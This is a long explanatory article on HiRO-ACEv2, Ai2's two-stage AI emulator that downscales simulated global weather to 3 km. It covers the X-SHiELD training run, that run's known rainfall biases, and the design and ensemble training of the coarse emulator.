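# HiRO-ACEv2: Ai2's AI system for simulating climate at 3 km resolution

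## What HiRO-ACEv2 does and why 3 km matters

HiRO-ACEv2 is an open AI system that simulates the Earth's atmosphere and produces maps of rain, wind and air pressure at a resolution of 3 km. The name stands for High Resolution Output Ai2 Climate Emulator, version 2. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built it with scientists at the chip maker NVIDIA and at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a climate-modelling centre of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Ai2 released it on 14 October 2026. The system imitates X-SHiELD, GFDL's physics-based model of the global atmosphere, which takes months on a supercomputer to simulate a decade.

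For every six hours of simulated time, HiRO-ACEv2 produces four fields, which are maps with one value at each grid point. The first is the precipitation rate, including snow, averaged over the preceding six hours. The other three are snapshots at the end of that period: sea level pressure, and the eastward and northward wind 10 m above the ground, which together give the wind speed. The averaging matters for studying flash floods, because a cloudburst that drops 60 mm in one hour and then stops appears as 10 mm an hour for six hours. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) point out in the system's technical report, *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, that the rain also lags somewhat behind the wind and pressure because storms move during the six hours.

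Ai2's *HiRO-ACEv2* announcement claims that, given coarse data from X-SHiELD, the part of the system that adds fine detail matches X-SHiELD's own 3 km statistics to within 3%, even for values that only one data point in a million exceeds. It also claims that the whole system generates global 3 km data for about 1/300th of the cost of running X-SHiELD, not counting the simulation it learned from. Between 65°S and 65°N, the band that Kwa and colleagues test, a single snapshot contains about 48 million grid points, so on average about 48 of them exceed the one-in-a-million threshold at any moment. The accuracy claim is therefore about the most violent spots in the world's storms on an ordinary day, not a once-in-a-millennium flood in a particular town.

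### What a 100 km grid leaves out

An atmosphere model divides the globe into cells and stores a single value per cell for each quantity, such as temperature, humidity or wind, at each height. The resolution is the width of a cell. To keep the computation manageable over simulations of decades or centuries, conventional climate models often use cells about 100 km wide, each much larger than Greater London.

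HiRO-ACEv2 divides each coarse cell into a 32 × 32 grid, so one value becomes 1,024. Globally, 64,800 coarse cells become about 66 million fine ones. The figures "100 km" and "3 km" are rounded. The coarse grid's spacing is one degree, or 111 km at the equator, and X-SHiELD's own cells are about 3.25 km wide.

The eye of a hurricane, its calm centre, is typically 32 to 64 km wide, according to NOAA. A single 100 km cell can contain the whole eye and part of the ring of violent wind around it, and the cell's values then blend the two and match neither. At 3 km, ten to twenty cells span the eye. *HiRO-ACE* (Perkins, Kwa and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the system's first version, shows a cyclone over the sea near southern China. On the 100 km grid, the cyclone is a round blob of rain that fades outwards from a peak of about 300 mm a day. The 3 km map that the system generated from it has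 a compact core with more than 500 mm a day and separate bands of rain farther out, as the same storm has in X-SHiELD.

Averaging weakens thunderstorm rainfall even more. Isolated storms over tropical oceans account for many of the highest rain rates in X-SHiELD, above 1,000 mm a day, but averaging to 100 km reduces these to 100 to 200 mm a day. Nobody can simply undo this, because different rain patterns can have the same average. If a tenth of a cell has rain at 1,000 mm a day and the rest is dry, the average is 100 mm a day, the same as if steady rain fell at 100 mm a day over the entire cell. The second case is far more common. Perkins and colleagues estimate that only about 0.2% of moderate tropical rain rates go with an extreme at 3 km.

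Over land, the grid also flattens the terrain because each cell has a single surface height. The Bora, a cold wind that blows down Croatia's coastal mountains to the Adriatic, depends on a slope that takes up only part of a 100 km cell, so the coarse grid has hardly any slope for the air to run down. Terrain also affects rain, and Perkins, Watt-Meyer and Bretherton (2026) write in *HiRO-ACE*, the announcement of the first version, that rainfall in complex terrain can change by 50% or more within a few kilometres.

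The missing detail matters because thunderstorms carry heat and moisture from the surface to the upper atmosphere through columns of rising air a few kilometres wide, which a model with 100 km cells cannot represent directly. Its designers have to use a formula, called a parameterisation, to estimate from a cell's average temperature and humidity how much air rises in storm clouds, how much rain falls and where the heat ends up. Perkins and colleagues describe such formulas as subjective and uncertain. A model with cells narrower than about 5 km can do without the formula for deep storm clouds, because the equations of motion produce the clouds directly. Such models are called storm-resolving, and X-SHiELD is one. It still relies on formulas for processes smaller than its cells, such as the growth of raindrops.

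### Why rare events need many simulated years

If a rainstorm hits a given town once in 100 years on average, a ten-year simulation has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing at least one. Collecting ten such storms takes around 1,000 simulated years, and the count would still vary by about three either way by chance, so the estimated frequency would be uncertain by roughly a third.

Those years don't have to be consecutive. Researchers can simulate the same decade a hundred times, with the same sea temperatures and greenhouse gases but slightly different starting weather, and pool the results. A set of simulations that differ only by chance is called an ensemble. Perkins names large ensembles as the use for HiRO-ACE in *Climate Modeling @ Ai2*, a set of slides on the group's work.

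Storm-resolving models require too much computing for this. A grid 32 times finer has 1,024 times as many columns of air, and it also needs shorter time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross much more than one cell per step. As a rule of thumb, the amount of computing grows by a factor of 32³, or about 33,000. The January announcement compares the energy for one decade-long run with the electricity an average US household uses in 21 years, which is modest for a single run but prohibitive for hundreds. Time is the tighter limit. At the speed Perkins and colleagues report for X-SHiELD, 0.12 simulated years a day on 27,648 processor cores, simulating a thousand years would take about 23 years.

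### Emulators, downscaling and forecasts

An emulator is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the behaviour of a slower physics-based model from examples of its output. In *AI and climate modeling update*, on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) writes that emulators have been used successfully for tasks such as producing larger ensembles, tuning climate models and attributing events to their causes. He thinks they succeed partly because researchers can check an emulator directly against the model it imitates and so judge how far to trust it. He counts HiRO-ACEv2 among the emulators that appear to do well "in limited situations", and adds that none of them is a real climate model yet.

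Comparing HiRO-ACEv2 with X-SHiELD can't reveal errors that the two share. Ai2 warns in the *HiRO-ACEv2* model card, the page that accompanies the download, that the 3 km output represents X-SHiELD and not observations. If X-SHiELD makes some type of storm too strong, a perfect emulator will do so too.

Downscaling, which predates AI, means producing fine-resolution fields from coarse-resolution ones. In dynamical downscaling, a coarse global model supplies the conditions along the edges of a region, and a second, physics-based model simulates the inside at high resolution. This takes less computing than simulating the whole globe at that resolution, because the region typically covers only a few percent of it, but it still takes a lot. Statistical downscaling replaces the second model with a relationship between coarse fields and local conditions, which researchers fit to past data. It takes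 little computing, but researchers must fit it separately for each region, and it fails if the relationship changes.

Both methods inherit the coarse model's large-scale weather, including its errors. GFDL's *Western United States wintertime precipitation response to warming*, which used X-SHiELD to study mountain rain and snow, found it important to represent local flow over the mountains and shifts in the global circulation consistently, which neither conventional climate models nor regional downscaling manages. HiRO-ACEv2 tries to keep that consistency by learning both its coarse weather and its fine detail from the same X-SHiELD run. Its downscaling is statistical, but it uses one neural network trained on nearly the whole globe instead of a separate fit for each region. Like other statistical methods, it may be wrong where the relationship between coarse and fine weather differs from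 the one in its training data.

HiRO-ACEv2 simulates climate rather than forecasting weather. A forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and aims to predict the weather at a particular place and date, which is possible for perhaps two weeks ahead. Bretherton (2024) explains in *The Ai2 Climate Emulator* that a climate simulation also works by simulating day-to-day weather. After the first weeks, however, the simulated weather is unrelated to the real sequence of days, and only its statistics are informative, such as how often hurricanes form or how hard it rains in the worst hours of a decade. A simulated hurricane in September 2017 has that month's real sea temperatures beneath it but does not correspond to any observed hurricane.

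Weather forecasting and climate simulation call for different designs. *ACE2* (2025), the paper on a forerunner of HiRO-ACEv2's coarse half, points out that existing machine-learning weather models could not show how the atmosphere responds to changed sea temperatures or greenhouse gases. Ai2 has a separate model for forecasts, Vernier, which sharpens NOAA's operational forecasts 30-fold. HiRO-ACEv2 was trained only on simulations, whereas Vernier, according to Ai2's *Introducing Vernier*, was trained only on weather station data.

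### One six-hour step through the system

HiRO-ACEv2 consists of two neural networks that run one after the other. The first, ACE2S-X-SHiELD ("the coarse emulator"), simulates global weather at 100 km resolution. The second, HiROv2 ("the downscaling model"), turns 100 km fields into 3 km fields.

The coarse emulator simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. To get from midnight to 06:00, it takes in the state of the atmosphere at midnight, the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide level that the user has prescribed, and a set of random numbers. It returns the state at 06:00, which becomes the input for the step to noon, and so on for as many years as the user likes. The system produces an ensemble of simulations by starting from the same state with different random numbers, which lead to slightly different conditions after six hours and entirely different weather within weeks.

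The downscaling model runs afterwards, and only where someone needs detail. The smallest area it handles is a square of 16 by 16 degrees, large enough for a hurricane. For a square of that size, it takes 256 values each for rain, the two wind components and pressure from the coarse emulator's 06:00 output, and combines them with fixed 3 km maps of surface height and of land and sea. It then generates 512 × 512 values for each of the four fields. Many different 3 km patterns fit the same coarse input, so the model also uses random numbers, which let a user generate several versions of the same storm.

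The coarse emulator runs from its own 100 km state and never uses the fine maps. A researcher can therefore simulate a decade with little computing, search it for storms and add detail only to those. Kwa and colleagues did this with the tropical cyclones in a ten-year run, downscaling each one eight times at the moment of its strongest coarse wind. However, the downscaling model processes each six-hourly map independently, so a storm's fine structure can change abruptly from one map to the next.

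Ai2 trained the two networks separately. The downscaling model learned from coarsened data (X-SHiELD output averaged from 3 km to 100 km), not from the coarse emulator's output. For the two models to work together, the emulator's weather has to closely resemble coarsened X-SHiELD weather, and the downscaling model has to turn such weather into correct 3 km statistics. Kwa and colleagues test these two conditions separately before testing the complete system.

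### What changed from the first version

The first version, HiRO-ACEv1, appeared as a paper in December 2025, and Ai2 announced it in January 2026. It had the same two-stage design but produced only rain at 3 km. HiRO-ACEv2 adds wind and pressure, so users can study windstorms such as the Bora, or a hurricane's wind and rain together.

The other advance is in simulating extreme rainfall. In a perfect-prediction test, researchers give the downscaling model coarsened X-SHiELD data and compare its output with the 3 km original, so the coarse emulator's errors don't affect the result. HiROv1 did well in this test up to about 500 mm a day, a rate exceeded by one data point in 10,000. At the one-in-a-million level, its rainfall rate was only 78% of X-SHiELD's. Ai2's *HiRO-ACE* model card for that version lists the strongest isolated storms over tropical oceans as a weakness.

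| | HiRO-ACEv1 | HiRO-ACEv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km output | Rain | Rain, eastward and northward wind, sea level pressure |
| Coarse input to the downscaling model | Rain, eastward and northward wind | The same, plus sea level pressure |
| Fixed 3 km maps | Surface height | Surface height, land fraction |
| One-in-a-million rain rate in the perfect-prediction test | 78% of X-SHiELD's | Within 3% of X-SHiELD's |

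Most of the gain comes from changes in how Ai2 trained the downscaling model. The coarse emulator is also new, but its results are more mixed. The old emulator formed too many tropical cyclones. The new one produces a number closer to X-SHiELD's, but its errors in long-term average rain and wind are slightly larger.

### What Ai2 released

Anyone can download the trained weights of both networks under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification, though the model card lists research and education as the intended uses. The download includes starting states, sea temperatures and the other inputs for 2014 to 2023. To run the system, a user edits one settings file for each stage and starts a script. The code is also under Apache 2.0. Its README, which ecosyste.ms' *ACE* page reproduces, points newcomers to workshop notebooks that run HiRO-ACE on free graphics processors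 in Google Colab, an online programming service.

People who only want to view the output can use Ai2's web demo, which shows ready-made results from HiROv1, HiROv2 and X-SHiELD side by side and lets them zoom in on a region. The training data are also public. They consist of 15.8 terabytes from SHiELD, a 100 km relative of X-SHiELD used for the coarse emulator's first training, and the X-SHiELD data. Outside researchers can use them to repeat Ai2's comparisons or train their own emulator on the same simulated decade.

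## The X-SHiELD simulation that supplied the training data

All the 3 km weather data that Ai2 used to train HiRO-ACEv2 comes from one X-SHiELD run covering the 11 years from 2013 to 2023. Perkins and colleagues describe it as one of the longest simulations to date with a storm-resolving model. At the speed they report, the run needed about three months of continuous computing on GFDL's supercomputer, Gaea. It used more than 800 gigajoules of energy.

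### Setting up the run

X-SHiELD stands for eXperimental System for High-resolution prediction on Earth-to-Local Domains. According to *GFDL X-SHiELD*, a documentation page from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), the model combines GFDL's FV3, which solves the equations of motion for the air, with a modified version of the physics in NOAA's Global Forecast System (GFS), which handles processes that the grid cannot represent. FV3 calculates the vertical acceleration of air directly, whereas many coarse models assume that pressure always balances the weight of the air above. That assumption works for averages over 100 km, where air rises slowly, but it fails inside a thunderstorm.

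X-SHiELD uses a "cubed sphere" grid, which wraps the six faces of a cube around the globe. Each face has 3,072 × 3,072 cells, each about 3.25 km wide. On an ordinary latitude-longitude grid, the cells would narrow towards the poles and the model would need very short time steps. The grid has 79 vertical layers, which follow the terrain near the ground and flatten out higher up, for a total of about 4.5 billion cells.

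The run started at midnight UTC on 1 January 2013 from a GFS analysis, which is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere. From then on, the modellers supplied the observed carbon dioxide concentration from NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory, and sea surface temperatures and sea ice from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecast model.

Most settings follow an X-SHiELD configuration from 2022, but the modellers used newer formulas for the growth of cloud droplets, raindrops and ice. They also tuned uncertain constants to improve radiation flows, low cloud cover over the oceans and tropical cyclone activity. A realistic number of cyclones in this run is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it would be in an untuned model.

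### Real seas, simulated weather

As in any climate simulation, the simulated weather diverged from the real sequence of weather within weeks, so by February 2013 its storms no longer matched real ones. Sea surface temperatures, however, continued to follow the historical record and influenced the simulated weather throughout the run. Warm water heats and moistens the air above it, which makes thunderstorms more likely. During the strong El Niño of 2015–16, the central and eastern tropical Pacific was unusually warm both in reality and in X-SHiELD, so the simulation's tropical rain should have shifted eastwards, as the real rain did.

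Checking the run against observations therefore means comparing statistics, such as average rainfall over ten Augusts. A second run with the same ocean conditions but a slightly different initial state would have produced different hurricanes, so some of the differences between X-SHiELD and an emulator or the real world are due to chance.

### From model output to matched pairs

One snapshot of a three-dimensional field, such as temperature, takes up about 18 gigabytes at full resolution. Saving a snapshot every six hours for ten years would fill about 260 terabytes, and the coarse emulator needs several such fields. X-SHiELD therefore averaged its three-dimensional fields over blocks of 8 × 8 cells as it ran and saved them on a 25 km grid. It kept full resolution only for selected surface fields, including rain, wind at 10 m and sea level pressure.

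Perkins and colleagues then transferred the 25 km fields to a 1° grid by conservative remapping. This gives each new cell the average of the old cells it overlaps, weighted by area of overlap, which keeps the global total of water or energy the same. They also merged the 79 layers into 8, weighting each by its mass of air. The remapping left sharp steps at high latitudes, where lines of longitude converge. Beyond about 77°, a 1° cell is narrower than the 25 km cells it averages, so several neighbours can share one value before an abrupt jump. To soften these steps, the researchers rewrote each field as a sum of smooth waves around the globe and converted it back.

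The grid for the fine fields had to line up exactly with the coarse grid, so the researchers divided each 1° cell into 32 × 32 smaller cells and remapped the 3.25 km output onto them.

| Data | Grid | Cells per layer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-SHiELD's own grid | Cubed sphere, 3.25 km | 57 million | Running the simulation |
| Saved three-dimensional fields | Cubed sphere, 25 km | 0.9 million | Saving storage |
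| Coarsened data | 180 × 360 (1°) | 64,800 | Training the coarse emulator; input for the downscaling model |
| Fine data | 5,760 × 11,520 | 66 million | Target for the downscaling model |

The fine grid has more cells than X-SHiELD but no more information. At 60° latitude, its cells are only about 1.7 km wide from east to west, while X-SHiELD's are still about 3.25 km. Perkins and colleagues expected the changing cell width to cause trouble, so they left out the polar regions and trained the first downscaling model only on latitudes between 66°S and 70°N.

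Each pair consists of a coarse map and the fine map for the same moment, and nine years of six-hourly output yield about 13,000 global pairs. The downscaling model learns from them which kinds of fine pattern go with a given coarse one. Averaging removes even more from wind than from rain, because opposite winds cancel. For example, a 100 km cell might contain the centre of a Northern Hemisphere hurricane, with a 40 m/s eastward wind on its southern side and a 40 m/s westward wind on its northern side. The average eastward wind would then be close to zero, and the coarse map may show almost no wind where the region's winds are strongest.

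Rain is a six-hour average in these data, whereas wind and pressure are snapshots. Snapshots of rain at midnight and 06:00 would miss a thunderstorm that lasted from 01:00 to 02:00, but averages add up to the true total. The coarse emulator is constrained to conserve moisture, which requires that total because the amount of water that leaves the air during a step depends on all the rain in that step.

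Wind and pressure describe the atmosphere at one moment, and averaging would blur them. A hurricane moving at 20 km/h covers 120 km in six hours, so a six-hour average would smear its ring of strong wind along the track and weaken the peak. The rain is averaged, so it is smeared in this way. In the same hurricane, the middle of the rain area lies about 60 km behind the point of lowest pressure, and the downscaling model learns this offset as if it were a property of hurricanes.

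### Training years and the held-out year

Ai2 discarded the 2013 output because a model that starts from another system's analysis needs time to reach its own balance. The air adjusts within weeks, but soil moisture can take many months. Ai2 trained both networks on 2014 to 2022 and held out 2023 for testing.

The single test year, 2023, provides enough data to check global statistics of extremes. Between 65°S and 65°N, it contains about 70 billion fine-grid values of each field, so about 70,000 of them exceed the one-in-a-million threshold, though many of these come from the same storms. One year is too short to reveal a modest error in average rainfall at a particular place, because rainfall there varies so much from year to year.

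To test long-term averages, Perkins and colleagues compared ten-year runs of the coarse emulator with all ten years from 2014 to 2023, nine of which the emulator had trained on. They still consider this a strong test, because training optimised very short forecasts, not ten-year averages. The argument is mostly right, but the way they chose a model weakens it a little. For the first version of the system, they trained the emulator four times from different random starts, compared ten-year runs of the best three with X-SHiELD, and kept one partly because its long-term averages matched well. Those runs included 2023, so the held-out year had a small influence on which emulator they released, even though no network trained on it.

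The climate in 2023 is also nearly the same as in the nine years before it. Testing on that year can therefore show how well the system handles weather that was not in its training data, but not how well it handles a warmer climate.

### X-SHiELD's rain against observations

Matching X-SHiELD to within 3% is more useful if X-SHiELD is close to reality. Much of the published evidence on its realism comes from earlier, shorter runs without the newer cloud formulas or the tuning, so it applies only indirectly to the training data.

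*The Precipitation Response to Warming and CO2 Increase* (2024), a paper based on two-year X-SHiELD runs, reports that storm-resolving models produce more realistic distributions of rain rates than the conventional models in CMIP6, an international collection of climate simulations. GFDL also compared X-SHiELD's average winter precipitation in California with that of its 50 km model, AM4. X-SHiELD confines rain and snow more precisely to the Sierra Nevada, while in AM4 more of it spills over into the Central Valley.

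A Google paper, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024), compared daily tropical rain from several models with IMERG, a rainfall dataset built mainly from satellite measurements. The X-SHiELD data came from a run covering January 2020 to January 2021. Google's NeuralGCM, which combines equations of motion with a neural network, came closer than X-SHiELD to the observed frequencies of both light and extreme rain.

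NeuralGCM had an advantage because it was trained on IMERG data from earlier years. The researchers averaged all the data to a 2.8° grid, with cells about 310 km wide, so the comparison cannot show whether X-SHiELD simulates storms realistically at 3 km resolution. But it suggests that X-SHiELD's mix of light and heavy rain is inaccurate even over large areas, where errors in a shower's exact position no longer matter.

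### Organised storm systems

Much tropical rain falls from mesoscale convective systems, clusters of thunderstorms that share a cloud shield at least 100 km across and last from several hours to more than a day. They are a good test for a storm-resolving model because its grid is fine enough to simulate them, but that doesn't guarantee that individual storms will organise into clusters.

*Mesoscale Convective Systems Tracking Method Intercomparison (MCSMIP)* (Feng, Prein and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the storm-resolving models in DYAMOND, a project in which modelling centres simulate the same two 40-day periods. X-SHiELD took part in the winter period, which began on 20 January 2020. The researchers dropped the first ten days and searched the rest for cold cloud shields of at least 40,000 km² that persisted for four hours and contained heavy rain. They used ten tracking programs because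 the programs' estimates of how often such systems occur in the real world differ by a factor of two to three. The programs' results are much more consistent on how the models differ from the observations.

Averaged over all models, the frequency of storm systems in the tropics was within 8% of the observed value, but individual models ranged from 90% too few to 300% too many. The models simulated rain less accurately. In most of them, the systems were too small and short-lived and delivered 23% too little rain in total. The rain was also too intense. Real systems drop most of their rain at 2 to 4 mm an hour over wide areas, whereas in most models the largest share fell at 5 to 10 mm an hour. Some of this gap may come from the satellite data, since IMERG records less heavy rain than the radar on one of the satellites does.

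X-SHiELD avoided one of these errors. Over tropical oceans, rain in storm systems increases sharply once the water vapour overhead exceeds about 60 kg per square metre. Above that level, almost every winter simulation produced much heavier rain than observed, with X-SHiELD named as the exception by Feng and colleagues. Over land, rain in X-SHiELD and all the other models intensified at lower levels of water vapour than in the observations.

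Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of global Mesoscale Convective System simulations in a Global Storm-Resolving Model*, compared GFDL's storm-resolving model with two satellite datasets and a 25 km GFDL model in six regions where storm systems are common. Both models put the systems in the right places and seasons, but the storm-resolving model did better on their intensity and the time of day they occur. Both tended to make the systems last too long and grow too large, the opposite of the usual error in DYAMOND. Both also had difficulty with rainfall intensity.

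*How Well Do Current Global KM-Scale Models Simulate Storms* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written for a conference in May 2026, examined year-long runs of six more recent kilometre-scale models. The models reproduced the size and duration of storm systems reasonably well, but their rain areas were too small and their heavy rain was still too intense. Li and colleagues single out three of the six for particular strengths, and X-SHiELD is not one of them. GFDL's model differs from the others on size and duration, so X-SHiELD may not have every fault common to its class, but it most likely shares their over-intense rain, at least over land.

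### Tropical cyclones

There is less evidence for tropical cyclones. *Tropical cyclones in global storm-resolving models* (2021) evaluated nine models and found that they simulate cyclones more realistically than earlier models. The ten years of X-SHiELD data contain more than 500 cyclones, but no one seems to have published a comparison of these with observed storms.

Kwa and colleagues write that cyclones in X-SHiELD are distributed more like those in SHiELD, its 100 km relative, than those in ERA5. Since ERA5 draws on observations, this is a reason for some caution about where and how often X-SHiELD's cyclones form. The comparison is little help in judging their strength, because ERA5's grid is too coarse for the most intense storms.

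### What happens on a 220 m grid

The 3 km grid may be one cause of the over-intense rain. Storm-resolving models can produce "popcorn-like" rain (Owen, 2026, *How Fine Can Global Storm Models Get?*), scattered bursts that are too strong and too concentrated. The rising air in a thunderstorm is often only a few kilometres wide, so a 3 km model has one or two cells to represent it.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo tested this by running a global model, NICAM, with cells 220 m wide on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The run covers eight hours of 5 August 2016. Muser Press' *220-meter global atmospheric model improves rainfall simulations* (2026) reports that the popcorn-like bursts that appear around Typhoon Omais on a 3.5 km grid disappear on the 220 m grid. The team also tried different formulas for turbulence. With smaller cells, the choice of formula made less difference to the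 average rain at each latitude, but it still affected the clouds.

*Differences in the cloud, precipitation, and convection representation*, an earlier abstract from the same team (Matsugishi, Ohno and Satoh, 2024), suggests what goes wrong. The team found that as grid cells get finer, the vertical winds within them get faster, but the average over a few degrees gets weaker. They conclude that kilometre-scale models may be creating storms that are too large and too strong.

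An eight-hour simulation with one model cannot establish how large the error is in another, and X-SHiELD has different code and turbulence formulas. But its grid is almost the same as the 3.5 km grid that produced the popcorn convection. GFDL can't simply switch to smaller cells for the training data, because they would require far more computing. As a rule of thumb, computing grows with the cube of the grid refinement, so a 220 m version of the run would need about 3,000 times as much.

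Isolated storms over tropical oceans are the most prone to this error, and they account for many of X-SHiELD's highest rain rates. HiRO-ACEv2 could reproduce those rates to within 3% and still overstate real cloudbursts by much more. X-SHiELD's good result over the oceans in DYAMOND is only partly reassuring, because Feng and colleagues measured the average rain in large storm systems on a grid of about 28 km, which would smooth out most single-cell bursts.

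## How the coarse emulator simulates global weather at 100 km

The coarse emulator, ACE2S-X-SHiELD, learned from X-SHiELD data averaged to 100 km, which smooths out the cloudbursts that occupy single cells in the original simulation. ACE stands for Ai2 Climate Emulator, the 2 marks its second generation, and the S after the 2 stands for "stochastic", meaning that the model uses random numbers.

### What goes in and what comes out

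The emulator takes in 38 maps that describe the atmosphere on the 1° grid, about 2.5 million numbers, along with seven prescribed maps. It predicts the same 38 maps for six hours later, plus 14 others that aren't used as input to the next step. The table follows the list in *ACE2* and includes two outputs that Ai2 has added since, frozen precipitation and sea level pressure.

| Role | Maps |
|---|---|
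| Input and output (38) | Temperature, water, eastward and northward wind in each of eight layers; surface pressure; temperature of the land and ice surface; temperature and humidity at 2 m; eastward and northward wind at 10 m |
| Input only (7) | Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, sea surface temperature, carbon dioxide, surface height, and the fractions of land, open water and sea ice |
| Output only (14) | Precipitation, frozen precipitation, sea level pressure, six flows of radiation, two flows of heat from the surface (one of which gives the evaporation), moisture carried in by the wind, the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, and the temperature at 850 hPa |

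The emulator feeds only the 38 maps of the atmosphere's state back in for the next step. It does not feed back rain, so a storm affects the following six hours only through its changes to temperature, humidity and wind.

The eight layers divide the atmosphere by pressure, which falls from about 1,000 hPa at sea level to nearly zero at the top of the atmosphere. Over the sea, the lowest layer extends from the surface to about 900 hPa, or roughly the first 900 m. The top layer starts at about 52 hPa, roughly 20 km up, and includes all the air above that. The lower layers follow the terrain. On a plateau where the surface pressure is 600 hPa, the lowest layer is about 50 hPa thick, half as thick as over the sea. Each layer has one temperature per cell, so the emulator has no information about finer vertical structure, such as a shallow layer of cold air beneath warmer air. It must learn the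 average effect of such details from examples.

The model also takes in its own errors at each step, and over thousands of steps they could build up. *ACE2* reports no drift in a 1,000-year run of an earlier emulator. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000-year runs of ACE2S-SHiELD+, the network that Ai2 later adapted for HiRO-ACEv2. There was one run in each of four climates, and three were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, the water in the stratosphere dropped to near zero within a year, and the global near-surface temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The runs that Kwa and colleagues present last ten years, which is too short to reveal a fault this rare.

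### A neural network for a sphere

The emulator's network is a spherical Fourier neural operator, a design that Bonev, Kurth and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and Caltech and described in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023). It represents any map of the globe as a sum of waves, from those that span a hemisphere to those about two grid cells long. These waves are called spherical harmonics, and *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a tutorial, describes them as the sphere's counterpart to the sine and cosine waves of ordinary Fourier analysis.

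The network first expands its input into several hundred internal maps and then passes them through eight blocks. Each block does two things:

1. It converts the maps into waves, multiplies each wave by learned weights that depend only on its wavelength, and converts the result back into maps. This spreads information from place to place.
2. At each grid point separately, a small neural network combines the values of all the maps. This is where humidity, temperature and wind at one place affect one another.

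Because every wave covers the whole globe, a single block can carry an influence from any place to any other. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) counts this global reach as one of the design's advantages and lists the ACE models among those that use it. This reach matters because each step spans six hours, and a pressure wave travelling at the speed of sound covers about 7,000 km in that time. A network that combined only neighbouring cells would miss some of the causes of a change.

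An ordinary Fourier transform treats a world map as a flat sheet whose top edge joins its bottom edge, as if the Arctic bordered the Antarctic. In tests by Bonev and colleagues, a network using flat transforms remained stable for only 25 simulated days, while the spherical version ran for a year. The spherical version applies the same rules everywhere on the globe, but real weather depends on latitude, partly because the Earth's rotation deflects winds in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. The design can therefore include an additional learned map that marks position.

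For HiRO-ACEv2, Clark and colleagues widened the network from the first version's 384 internal maps to 512, which slowed the emulator from about 1,150 to 775 simulated years a day on one NVIDIA H100 processor. They did not carefully test whether the extra width helped with SHiELD data, but it clearly reduced the errors in five-year averages when they trained on ERA5.

### Keeping the amounts of air and water right

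The network's design doesn't prevent it from creating or destroying air. After each step, a fixed set of formulas called the corrector adjusts the output. It sets any negative amounts of water, rain or radiation to zero, then changes the surface pressure by the same amount everywhere to keep the total mass of dry air constant.

The corrector next multiplies rain everywhere by a single factor, so that the global average equals evaporation minus any increase in the water stored in the air. For example, if evaporation averages 3.00 mm a day over the globe and the stored water increases by 0.10 mm a day, rain must average 2.90 mm a day. If the network predicts 2.96, the corrector multiplies every rain rate by about 0.98. Finally, it sets the amount of moisture that the wind carries into or out of each column of air so that the column's water budget balances.

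Ai2 also applies the corrector during training, before scoring the output, so the network learns to work with it. In a test without these rules, reported in *ACE2*, the total mass of dry air strayed by up to 20 Pa of surface pressure, or about a trillion tonnes, and the global water budget was off by more than 0.2 mm a day at some steps. Conserving dry air reliably reduced the error in average surface pressure. Conserving moisture closed the water budget but did not always reduce the error in average rain across the networks Ai2 trained. The moisture correction scales all rain by the same factor, so it can't fix rain that falls in the wrong place.

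Clark and colleagues added a similar correction for energy, but Kwa and colleagues switched it off when they adapted the network. HiRO-ACEv2 therefore conserves dry air and water but is not guaranteed to conserve energy.

### Why the emulator has to be random

ACE2, the emulator's predecessor, was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Ai2 trained it to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a cell is equally likely to get 100 mm of rain a day or none, and nothing in the coarse state six hours earlier shows which. A forecast of 100 mm has a squared error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, for an average of 5,000. A forecast of 50 mm always has a squared error of 2,500. The network therefore learns to predict 50 mm, even though the cell never gets that amount.

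In *AIFS-CRPS*, a 2024 paper on a forecasting model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Lang, Alexe and colleagues link such smoothing to a "double penalty". A forecast that puts a sharp storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for predicting rain where none falls and again for missing the real storm. A forecast of light rain spread over both places is penalized less.

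Perkins and colleagues measured the blurring in a version of ACE2 they had trained on coarsened X-SHiELD data. They split its rain maps into waves of different lengths and compared the strength of each with X-SHiELD's. At the smallest scales the grid can represent, ACE2's rain had only a third of X-SHiELD's variability. The downscaling model learned from sharp coarse maps, in which faint rain usually means a weak storm, so given a blurred version of a strong storm, it would tend to generate a weak one at 3 km.

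ACE2S avoids this by generating one possible outcome instead of the average of all of them. At each step it receives 64 maps of random numbers. These control how the network rescales its internal maps between operations, so different random numbers lead to different but plausible weather. Using 64 maps had worked well with another dataset, and Perkins and colleagues did not tune the number further. They found that the noise has to be equally fine-grained all over the sphere. When they drew a separate random number for each grid cell, speckles appeared near the poles, where the cells are closer together.

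### Scoring two forecasts at once

Random input is no use if training still minimises squared error, because the network would simply learn to cancel it out. Perkins and colleagues therefore replaced squared error with a score for ensembles. During training, the emulator makes two forecasts, called members, from the same state with different random numbers. The main part of the score is the "almost fair" continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Lang and colleagues introduced. For members x₁ and x₂ and a true value y, it is

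score = ½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − 0.4875 |x₁ − x₂|

Lower is better. The first term is the members' average distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for the distance between them. Take a true value of 10:

| Members | Average distance from the truth | Credit for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 3 | 0.4875 × 6 = 2.925 | 0.075 |
| 11 and 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 and 26 | 13 | 0.4875 × 6 = 2.925 | 10.075 |

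Two members on either side of the truth score better than two identical members closer to it. But the network can't improve its score by making its forecasts as different as possible. Each member gets its own random numbers, so the network can't ensure that one is too high when the other is too low. If its forecasts vary too much, both members will often be far off on the same side, as in the last row.

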